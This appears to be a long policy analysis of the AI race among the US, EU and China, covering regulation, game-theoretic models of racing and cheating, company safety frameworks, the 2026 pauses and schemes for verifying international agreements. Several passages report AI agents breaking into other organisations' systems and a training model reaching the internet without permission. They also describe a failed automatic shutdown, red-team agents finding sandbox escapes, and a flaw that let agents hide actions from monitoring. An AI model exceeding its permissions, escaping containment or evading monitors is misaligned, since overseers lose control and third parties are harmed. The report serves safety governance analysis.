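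The postponement is only weak evidence that Europe is racing at the expense of safety. Late standards were a real problem, and the affected duties concern uses of AI rather than frontier research. The EU kept the duties on the most capable models. Those duties fall mainly on American companies, which suggests the EU was more willing to relax rules on its own businesses than rules on foreign ones. It would show more commitment by enforcing the rules on general-purpose models against a European developer such as Mistral, or by fining a US company despite the risk of American retaliation.

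### China

China regulates chatbots and other AI services offered to the public more tightly than the United States does, so Trump was wrong about these services when he told CBS that "China has no guardrails". Rules in force since August 2023 require providers of generative AI to prevent illegal content, including content that threatens state power. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video.

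His claim is closer to the truth for frontier research. The 2023 rules exclude companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a company could have AI do all its research without being covered. The nearest thing to a research rule is a separate 2023 measure on scientific ethics, which requires an ethics review and a second opinion from outside experts for some sensitive projects. These include projects to develop highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings where safety or health is at risk. It is unclear whether an AI system that designs other AI systems would count.

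The Chinese government's national AI safety framework, published in 2024 and revised in 2025, covers the possibility that people lose control of AI. The framework is guidance and, like the White House Accord, creates no duties for companies. But Chinese companies have more reason than American ones to follow official guidance, because the state can punish them in other ways if they don't.

China's state plans leave little room for a slowdown. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for an adoption rate for intelligent devices and AI agents of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. China could in principle meet those targets with existing models and hold back frontier research, but the plan also calls for more capable models.

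Beijing could probably restrain its companies faster than Washington could, since it can give instructions without passing a law. But foreigners cannot easily see private instructions or tell whether companies follow them, so China's control over its companies does not make its promises more credible abroad, even though it makes them easier to keep.

The table compares how the main rules treat AI that a company uses to build more AI.

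| Rules | Binding? | Coverage of internal AI research | What the government receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | No | Yes, under its wording on training and deployment | No regular reports |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | "Extensive" internal use, which the law does not define | Quarterly summaries and incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | As in California, for models with a link to New York | Quarterly summaries and incident reports |
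| EU AI Act | Yes | Probably, if the use is in the EU | General safety procedures and incident reports, with more on request |
| China's generative AI rules | Yes | None, if the public has no access | Nothing |

None of these governments requires companies to slow down automated AI research. The closest measure is the European Commission's power to order a company to reduce a risk, which the Commission can use only if it learns of the risk. Kwon and Casper contrast this with the American nuclear industry, where government inspectors work on site, and with medicine, where companies must submit trial plans to the regulator before testing a drug on people.

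### The race as an argument against rules

Opponents of regulation often argue that rules would let a rival win the race. A law slows only the companies it covers, so a country that regulates alone falls behind and still faces whatever its rival builds. Trump told CBS, "If we don't have it, China's going to have it." Companies have used the same argument. In a March 2025 submission to the US government, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

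Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it fails even on its own terms. It rests on three assumptions, all of which he rejects:

- **A lead will last.** The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so speed buys only a brief advantage.
- **Rules slow companies down a great deal.** Clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and research on environmental regulation has generally found small effects on competitiveness.
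- **Going faster makes a country safer.** Without safeguards, rivals and criminals get the same dangerous tools, and each country's haste adds to a danger that all of them share.

The first point is consistent with Arbel and Tokson's view and has the same weakness, since comparisons between public models leave out what a company keeps for its own research. Fast diffusion also weakens the case for one country regulating alone, because if Chinese companies can soon match any American model, American rules will not keep a dangerous ability out of the world for long.

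The evidence on the second point comes largely from other industries. A car maker can recover from spending a year on meeting a new emissions standard, but a year could be decisive in AI if progress accelerates. The leading AI companies, however, do not behave as though rules would ruin them. Vice President Vance has complained that they are asking to be regulated, according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. The companies may be sincere, or they may want rules that smaller competitors would find harder to meet.

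Abiri also argues against a position that is easy to refute. He defines the Regulation Sacrifice as the view that every extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk. A more moderate opponent would say only that some rules do more harm than good, which has to be judged for each rule separately.

In the worked example, two fast states can expect 17 each if L is 100. If one of them adopts a rule that lowers the chance of catastrophe from 22% to 20%, and its chance of winning falls from 50% to 49%, it can expect 0.80 × 49 − 0.20 × 100 = 19.2, so it gains even if the other state changes nothing. If its chance of winning falls to 40%, it can expect only 12 and is worse off than without the rule. The rule is worthwhile as long as the chance of winning stays above about 46%, or about 41% if L is 300.

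A prisoner's dilemma therefore rules out only those unilateral safety rules that slow a company too much for the risk they remove. Incident reports, quarterly summaries and outside audits occupy few of a company's staff and need not delay its research. They may not reduce the danger much by themselves, but even a modest reduction would justify such a small burden. The race is a much better argument against a long compulsory delay before a company can use a new model, particularly if the rival accepts no such delay.

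The best reply to Abiri is that a country can reduce the risks of AI by moving fast. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* reports that Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", and that "Being first will better enable us to address those risks". A country with a large lead can stop to test a dangerous model without falling behind, which a country level with its rival cannot do. The leader can also use its best systems to repair software before attackers have comparable ones. If the rival is more reckless, a victory for the leader may even be the safest outcome available.

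This argument is strongest in cyber security, where an early start directly helps the defender. It is weaker for loss of control, which the leader would be the first to encounter. Beijing can also make the same argument just as well. If both governments believe that safety depends on being first, both will move fast, and neither is likely to gain the lead that was supposed to give it time for caution.

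Even if the United States got well ahead, it would be safer only if it then slowed down, and officials have not said what discovery would make them do so. To decide when to slow down, they would also need to know what the companies' internal systems can do. Requiring companies to report this is therefore useful to a government whether or not it believes in speed, and opposing even that requirement is hard to reconcile with the claim that the country is going fast for the sake of safety.

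## Company promises to pause, and the pauses of 2026

AI companies have made their own safety promises since 2023, most of them voluntary. A company may fall behind its competitors if it keeps a promise, and it risks some embarrassment if it doesn't. Until 2026 the companies mostly kept the promises that required little sacrifice and weakened some that required more. Then their AI agents broke into other organisations' computer systems, and OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed some of their most valuable work.

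### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three other companies made eight commitments to the Biden administration. They promised, among other things, to test new models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased model weights from theft and share information about risks, but none of the commitments required a company to pause. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

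In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how well the 16 companies had kept the eight commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording. A company got a point if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest with their co-authors.

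The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%. The results for individual promises varied even more.

| Promise | Companies that showed they kept it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Join or set up a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
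| Share information with governments | 2 |
| Test models for every risk on the White House's list | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

A company can join a forum without giving anything away. All 16 companies got the point for joining one because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI (2023) had already claimed that it met this commitment by helping to found the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with governments, because they had signed agreements that let the institute test their models.

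Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. This promise matters a great deal in a race between states, because a rival that steals the weights gets the model without doing the research. But Wang and colleagues measured disclosure as much as conduct, so a low score does not prove that a company's security was poor. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about how they guard their weights, and most of the commitments did not require them to publish anything.

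Some of the high scores are generous too. The best average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated images and audio, but half of the companies made no models that generate these and got the points automatically. A high score also doesn't show that a promise changed anything, because a company may have done the same work without it. For example, all 16 companies described what their models could do, but they also do this to sell them.

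Even a numerical promise can be impossible for outsiders to check. OpenAI pledged to devote at least 20% of its computing power to safety, but Jan Leike, a safety researcher who had left the company, claimed that it had not done so. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then reaffirmed the pledge. Outsiders could not tell who was right because only OpenAI could see how it used its computing power, and it could decide what counted as safety.

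### Promises to stop

The commitments that 16 companies made in Seoul in May 2024 were more demanding, because the companies said they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. Each company was to publish a safety framework explaining when a risk would be too high. But each company sets its own limits and judges whether it has reached them. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company among the 16. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, made commitments through the AI Industry Alliance of China. These cover testing, security and transparency, so they are closer to the White House list than to the Seoul promise.

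Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASL), each requiring stronger safeguards than the one below. If Anthropic did not have the safeguards a model needed, it was supposed to hold the model back and pause development.

The policy had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic used ASL-3 safeguards for the first time when it released Claude Opus 4, after its tests suggested that the model might help novices build biological weapons. But Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* points out that Anthropic had also promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It had described in general terms which abilities would put a model in ASL-4, but it had not set out the detailed early-warning tests it had promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated"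 and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic had disclosed the change only in a marked-up document linked from its list of revisions.

The third version of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, weakened the promise to pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. A player in a stag hunt who expects the other player to defect reasons the same way. The argument is serious because one company's pause does little for safety if its competitors release equally dangerous models a few months later.

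The exception is also convenient for Anthropic, which decides whether its own lead is significant. In a close race no company has a large lead, so the promise lapses when the pressure to cut corners is strongest. Obsolete had asked in 2025 what a commitment means if a company can retract it without public scrutiny. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the strategy behind the policy. Anthropic wants to stay near the front so that other companies copy its safety practices, but thezvi argues that this also pushes them to build more powerful AI sooner.

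OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains a similar exception. TechRider's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice* reports that the April 2025 version left open the possibility of releasing a model with "critical" risk if a competitor had already released a similar one. OpenAI's earlier policy had ruled out releasing any model above medium risk. If every company has such an exception, the first to release a dangerous model frees the others to release similar ones.

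The frameworks also specify when AI that speeds up AI research becomes a concern. The OpenAI and Google entries below come from the 2025 versions of those companies' frameworks.

| Company | When AI's contribution to research becomes a concern |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI lets the company make two years of progress in one |
| OpenAI, "High" | Each researcher gains the equivalent of a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant |
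| OpenAI, "Critical" | For several months, AI cuts the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | AI substantially speeds up progress (for example, doubling the 2020–2024 rate), or could replace a whole team of AI researchers at similar cost |

OpenAI made the strictest promise on paper, which was to halt further development at the "Critical" level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Google concentrated on protecting the model from theft and showing that it was safe before using it widely inside the company. But a company could argue for a long time about whether it had reached any of these limits. For example, METR's estimated range for the speed-up at Anthropic includes both a modest improvement and a clear breach of a limit set at double speed.

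### The incidents and the first pauses

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, usually during tests of the models' hacking abilities. The best-known incident was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model*, Google's incidents happened in May, and the company disclosed them in September after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. Google had promised to share information about risks but took four months to tell the public, though it may have told officials privately before then.

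OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work.

| Company and month | What it stopped or delayed | For how long | Has the work resumed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run | Yes |
| Anthropic, August | Outside tests of hacking ability, and some riskier training | Several weeks for the training | Apparently, for the training |
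| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | Yes, on 1 October |
| OpenAI, September | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No fixed period | Unclear |
| Anthropic, November | Training of its next frontier model | At least six weeks | Due to start in January 2027 |

OpenAI's first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had stopped some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) meant to prepare models for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic announced its own pauses at the end of August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

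The September pause was broader, and more is known about it. On 20 September a model in training reached the internet without permission. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and that someone began reviewing it three minutes later. But an automatic shutdown failed, and stopping the run took about another two and a half hours, a delay that would make a promise to stop a dangerous model less useful.

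During the pause, OpenAI's researchers looked for other ways that AI models could escape their restricted environments. They gave teams of AI agents some code and hints and asked them to break out. The agents found previously unknown flaws, some of which let them reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these and restarted training after "11 days", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Its models now train on stored copies of web pages instead of the live internet.

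OpenAI alone decided that its protections were sufficient to resume training, while admitting that future models might find other gaps. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had also found weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had fixed all the flaws affecting the safeguards it relies on, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that METR and Redwood had not verified this.

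The September pause was short compared with the pace of research. If software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, a company that makes no progress for 11 days falls about 5% behind where it would have been. The actual loss was probably smaller, because OpenAI's staff could work on other things. Expensive computers may have stood idle, but OpenAI got a thorough security test, which it needed anyway.

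Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra could cost OpenAI more, since it cannot sell a model it has not released. KTVU reports that the company's researchers had raised safety concerns and that OpenAI wanted to balance the model's abilities against unauthorised behaviour. Holding back a release protects the public from some kinds of misuse, but the company can still use the model in its own research. A withheld release therefore does much less than a training pause to slow the automation of AI research.

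### Amodei's proposal for a slowdown

The employees' letter of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown but did not commit any company to one. In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the improvement of AI so that safety work can keep up.

Amodei gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown how a large group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had set them. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

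Researchers called for a pause as early as 2023, but Amodei thinks a pause then would have achieved little. The models of the time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so studying them would have revealed little about how to control dangerous ones. Current models show these problems, so researchers can learn from them. He believes an extra year or two of this research, before AI reaches critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

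Amodei does not want companies to stop training models. He proposes that they take enough time to make each model safe, and he sets out three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives outside experts the kind of access its own employees have. The experts check that it follows its safety practices, report incidents and help to assess both the finished models and the way it trains them.
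2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Most of the slowdown would come from the other steps, which depend on competitors and governments, so Anthropic's initial commitment did not slow its research. Amodei admits that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals can agree on.

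Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage or the American lead. If every company slowed down together, the leaders would stay in front. Alberto observes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate frontier research, so both would benefit. Some commentators dismissed Amodei's essay as marketing before Anthropic's stock market listing. A company can gain from a proposal and still be right about the danger, but its support is then weaker evidence that it is willing to make sacrifices.

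The heads of rival companies responded warmly. Altman agreed that pacing was needed and said that OpenAI would also adopt embedded evaluators with employee-level access. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Of the three, only Altman is reported to have promised anything specific.

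The two governments were less receptive. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI industry. Amodei made that reading easier by also supporting restrictions on the chips and chip-making equipment that China can buy. He wanted any slowdown to preserve the American lead, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the state that is behind is already harder to persuade.

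Anthropic's own research was speeding up while Amodei was writing. METR found that the company had apparently made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Amodei was asking for a collective slowdown, and METR was largely measuring work done before his essay, so the finding doesn't prove hypocrisy. But two years of progress in one is also the warning level in Anthropic's safety policy. Whether the company had reached it depends on how much of the speed-up came from AI, which METR was very uncertain about. After METR's report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood against the policy, ETV Bharat reports.

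### Letting evaluators in

Embedded evaluators are the easiest of Amodei's proposals to check, because outsiders can see who has access and on what terms. By mid-October, six METR employees had desks at Anthropic, company computers and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

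Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing part of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says it may give SecureBio more access later.

These terms followed a dispute over what evaluators could publish. Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over this because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic later became more open. The companies still choose their evaluators, which gives an evaluator who wants to be invited back a reason to soften its criticism. METR limits this problem by refusing payment for its work, although it accepts access and free use of the models.

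On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers them good choices but argues that OpenAI has not done what Altman promised. Their tasks are fairly narrow:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people working for four months on whether models could secretly act against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice.
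- **METR** will look for harmful behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It had proposed a much wider survey.
- **Transluce** will spend about six weeks examining OpenAI's tests of model behaviour, but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- **Goodfire** will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Most importantly, nobody is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Such checks were the main reason for embedded evaluators in Amodei's proposal.

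Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also regard the agreements as a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that he had seen outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access, and that nobody had a good answer when he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public promise. OpenAI reportedly dismissed the three for sharing information inappropriately while working with outside safety researchers. They therefore have a grievance against the company, but they also know its practices unusually well. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make remaining staff reluctant to speak openly to evaluators.

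OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, not as the fulfilment of Altman's pledge. The Accord calls only for an independent assessment of a company's controls, so four short projects may well satisfy it. The government's weak standard gave OpenAI a way to replace Altman's pledge with a weaker promise.

These arrangements are still a real change. METR and Redwood found weaknesses at OpenAI that the company then said it had fixed, which is more than most of the summit declarations have produced. OpenAI calls its agreements a first phase, so the next round should show whether it intends to keep Altman's promise. To keep it, OpenAI would need to let evaluators stay permanently, choose what to examine and report on whether the company follows its own rules.

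### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next frontier model from November to January. Pre-training is usually the first stage in building a model, when it learns from very large amounts of data. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that the company wanted to better protect its model weights and improve its models' alignment before starting.

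Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects, and it was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Anthropic was delaying a model partly to protect model weights, as it had promised to do in 2023. Companies scored worst on that promise in the White House study.

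Mathur describes only a delay in training, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models. According to Scripps News, Amodei wrote that setbacks in launching models internally and commercially had led to "costly delays". Anthropic had nevertheless updated its best models in the preceding months.

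The same report describes a new rule that is more relevant to automated AI research. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to help develop future ones. At the current rate of improvement, two weeks is about a tenth of the time software efficiency takes to double. But in the accelerating scenario described earlier, the ninth doubling would take only about two weeks, so the same wait would hold the company back much more. The wait would have less effect if the company could keep making rapid progress with its older models in the meantime.

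Amodei also proposed that Congress require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself and measures to control the pace of development. Under his proposal, regulators could block the training or internal use of a model if they found the risk unacceptable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic is voluntarily taking first steps towards this framework. He still considers a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and because AI has great benefits and he believes companies can build it safely.

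Amodei promised that Anthropic would stop if it ever no longer believed this, but he did not say what evidence would change his mind. thezvi asks him to say what that evidence would be and to explain better why he thinks AI can be built safely at all. Without a stated test, nobody outside the company could tell whether it had broken the promise.

### Costly signals or protection against lawsuits?

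A pause is good evidence of caution only if a reckless company would have been less likely to pause. The pauses after the break-ins are hard to interpret as evidence of caution. Even a company that did not care about shared risk would have wanted to stop its agents from attacking other organisations, because the victims could sue and customers could leave.

OpenAI had particular reason to worry. In November California sued the company, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links the agreements with evaluators to this kind of pressure. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* notes that OpenAI's September pause came shortly after reports that its agents had exceeded their tasks on US government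 websites. The lawsuit came too late to explain the earlier pauses, but the company could have foreseen legal trouble as soon as it learned what its agents had done.

Anthropic's November delay is better evidence. Amodei said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted it. A six-week delay is also a meaningful sacrifice in this industry. Leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so if Anthropic were three months ahead of a competitor, the delay could use up almost half of its lead. Chinese models are generally 6 to 12 months behind, so the delay would use up between 12% and 23% of Anthropic's lead over them.

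These figures are upper limits because Anthropic postponed a training run but continued its research. Even if it had lost all six weeks of software progress, it would be only about 19% below where it would otherwise have been. Better ideas found during the wait can go into the new model when training starts. The security work also gives Anthropic some commercial protection, since a thief who copied its weights could compete with it directly.

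How much a pause should change a competitor's view of a company depends on the circumstances. Suppose the competitor thinks there is a 40% chance that the company is careful, and would slow down itself only if that chance were above 45%, as in the worked example with L at 300. If 90% of careful companies and 80% of reckless ones would pause after a serious break-in, a pause raises the estimate only to about 43%, still below the threshold. If 50% of careful companies but only 20% of reckless ones would delay a model without such an incident, a delay raises it to about 63%. These percentages are invented, but the second pair describes Anthropic's decision in November more plausibly.

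Anthropic may have had a commercial motive for the delay, which it announced 11 days after listing its shares on 19 November and raising $81 billion. A serious accident could destroy much of the value of a company that investors now price at more than $1 trillion. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the shares were up 8%. The rise may have had other causes, but it does not suggest that investors regarded the delay as a large loss.

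Caution for commercial reasons can still make the world safer. If a company expects to pay for the harm it causes, it bears part of the shared risk itself and will take precautions without having promised to, as it would under the penalties discussed earlier. But courts can make a company pay for damage to Hugging Face or a government website much more easily than for a catastrophe, which might leave nobody able to sue and do more damage than the company's assets could cover. Legal pressure is therefore likely to produce pauses after small accidents, but it does less to prevent a very large one.

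Companies' promises were also a poor guide to when they would pause. Anthropic weakened its promise to pause in February 2026, then delayed its next model in November, although its policy apparently did not require the delay. OpenAI stopped training because it had lost control of its agents, not because a competitor or a government had made it keep a commitment.

A foreign government would learn even less from these pauses. If Anthropic waits six weeks, OpenAI and Google can carry on, so the Chinese government has no reason to conclude that the United States as a whole is slowing down. It also cannot check that Anthropic has really delayed the training run. Anthropic could provide stronger evidence in January, because it has said it may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress. It would need to publish beforehand the standard it is trying to meet, and let METR confirm whether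 it has met that standard before training begins.

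## Proposals that would let rivals check each other

Neither Chinese nor American officials can confirm that a company in the other country has delayed a training run as promised. Verification would make such promises easier to believe and could also remove the benefit of breaking them. Most current proposals rely on monitoring the chips that AI runs on, and estimates of how long the necessary technology would take to build range from one to five years.

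### How often a cheat must be caught

In the worked example with L at 100, two states that keep an agreement to be careful get 47 each. A state that secretly goes fast gets 57.7, so it gains 10.7 by cheating. If its rival finds out in time and goes fast too, the cheat gets only 17. With d as the chance of timely detection, a cheat can expect

$$57.7-40.7d$$

This is less than 47 once d exceeds 10.7/40.7, or about 26%. Inspectors could therefore miss most violations and still deter them. With L at 300, a state does not benefit from cheating on a careful rival even without inspections, so inspections serve only to reassure each state that the other is complying.

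Late detection is much less useful. Suppose the cheat has built a lead by the time its rival reacts, and wins the race that follows 70% of the time instead of 50%. It gets 0.78 × 70 − 0.22 × 100 = 32.6 after being caught, and the chance of detection has to exceed 43% to deter it. If the lead gives it more than about an 88% chance of winning, cheating is still the better choice even when detection is certain.

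| Situation (L = 100) | Chance of detection needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|
| The rival reacts in time | 26% |
| The rival reacts late, and the cheat wins 70% of the time | 43% |
| The rival reacts late, and the cheat wins 80% of the time | 62% |
| The rival reacts late, and the cheat wins 90% of the time | Cheating pays even if detection is certain |
| An undetected cheat wins 99% of the time instead of 90% | 38% |
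| Inspectors wrongly accuse an honest state 10% of the time | 34% |

The last row assumes that a false accusation starts a race, in which the honest state loses 30. This makes honesty worth less, so inspectors have to catch more cheats to make it the better choice. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest responding to doubtful evidence in stages. A state would first ask for an explanation, then investigate, then demand closer inspection, and only later demand a temporary shutdown or impose partial penalties. This would prevent many false alarms from starting a race, but each stage gives a real cheat more time.

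### What inspectors would need to see

An agreement on automated AI research would have to cover at least three activities, and they are not equally visible.

**Large training runs** are the easiest to observe, because they occupy thousands of advanced chips for months and use a lot of electricity. An agreement could limit their size, or require safety tests before a company uses the resulting model widely.

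**The computing power given to AI research agents** is harder to measure. Agents that design experiments can run on the same chips as agents that write software for customers. According to IFP, inspectors can often use a power meter to distinguish training from the use of a finished model, because training draws more power, in large synchronised peaks. But a meter would not show what a finished model was working on. Inspectors would need to know something about the agents' tasks, which are among a company's most valuable secrets.

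**Internal deployment** would not show up in tests of a company's public products. Chan and colleagues propose that companies report what share of research contributions AI produces, how they decide to use a system more widely inside the company, and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems. These reports would help a company's own government, but a foreign government would still need a way to check them.

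IFP also considers a rule that would allow reinforcement learning only if it aimed to make a model better aligned. IFP concedes that this aim may be impossible to verify even in principle, since the same technique can make a model safer or more capable.

Software progress is harder to see than data centres because a better algorithm takes up almost no space. Researchers may find it in experiments too small for inspectors to notice, and a company can start using it at once. Better algorithms also weaken any limit based on computing power. If training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, a model that needs 10,000 chips today will need about 625 in 18 months. IFP thinks efficiency may be improving faster, by a factor of at least ten a year. In the accelerating scenario described earlier, nine doublings in 17 months would reduce the 10,000 chips to about 20.

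Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit on computing power or capabilities is likely to hold indefinitely. They see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced systems while countries prepare defences against capabilities that will eventually spread. An agreement that slowed research agents down would give countries more time to prepare than one that did not.

### Six layers of checks

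Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four questions:

1. Did the company really run the work it declared?
2. Did that work follow the rules?
3. Did the company run anything else on the chips it declared?
4. Does anyone have a large number of undeclared chips?

A rival that wants to cheat needs to get past only one of these checks and will choose the weakest. Perfect records from every known data centre would be of little use if a government could easily hide another one.

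The paper describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle answer all four questions. The verifier could be a rival government or an international body, and nuclear arms control has used both.

| Layer | What the verifier observes | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Records that the chips keep of their own work | A state may be able to defeat them, and insecure chips may need replacing |
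| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chips |
| Sensors | Power use and other physical signs of activity | Matching the readings to particular work is an unsolved problem |
| Whistleblower programmes | Confidential reports from staff | Those involved may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Answers from staff | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, human sources and hacked systems | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

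The sensor layer shows how the hardware checks would work. A company declares what it ran and keeps copies of its model from different stages of training. A computer that both sides trust repeats a few randomly chosen steps to see whether it gets the same results. If the company has falsified 5% of the steps and the computer repeats 20, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one false step. Power meters are also used to estimate the site's total computing. If the declared work accounts for only 80% of that total, the company has to explain the other 20%.

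Model weights, data and code would stay secret. A technique called confidential computing lets each side put encrypted information into a protected part of a chip, where only a program that both have approved can read it. The program might release only "pass" or "fail", with a digital signature proving that the result is genuine. Nvidia, Google and China's Huawei have built or announced versions. Baker and colleagues expect skilled attackers could break the current versions.

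The layers that rely on people could be ready soonest, because they need no new technology. Rivals could probably evade the hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress. Cost depends largely on whether existing chips can stay in use. Some taps and sensors could go into today's data centres. Replacing insecure chips would be far more expensive, because a single advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

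Several weak layers can add up to a useful deterrent. If each of the six layers independently had a 5% chance of catching a cheat, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. That is just enough to deter cheating in the simplest version of the game. But false alarms add up in the same way, so a layer that flags honest states as often as dishonest ones makes the agreement less stable.

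### A data centre that both sides trust

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report led from the University of Oxford, describes a scheme in which countries would install special-purpose monitoring devices in their data centres. They would also build a separate data centre whose equipment and software both sides had checked. Sensitive information would be analysed there, so that governments could learn whether a declared activity had followed the rules without revealing the details to each other.

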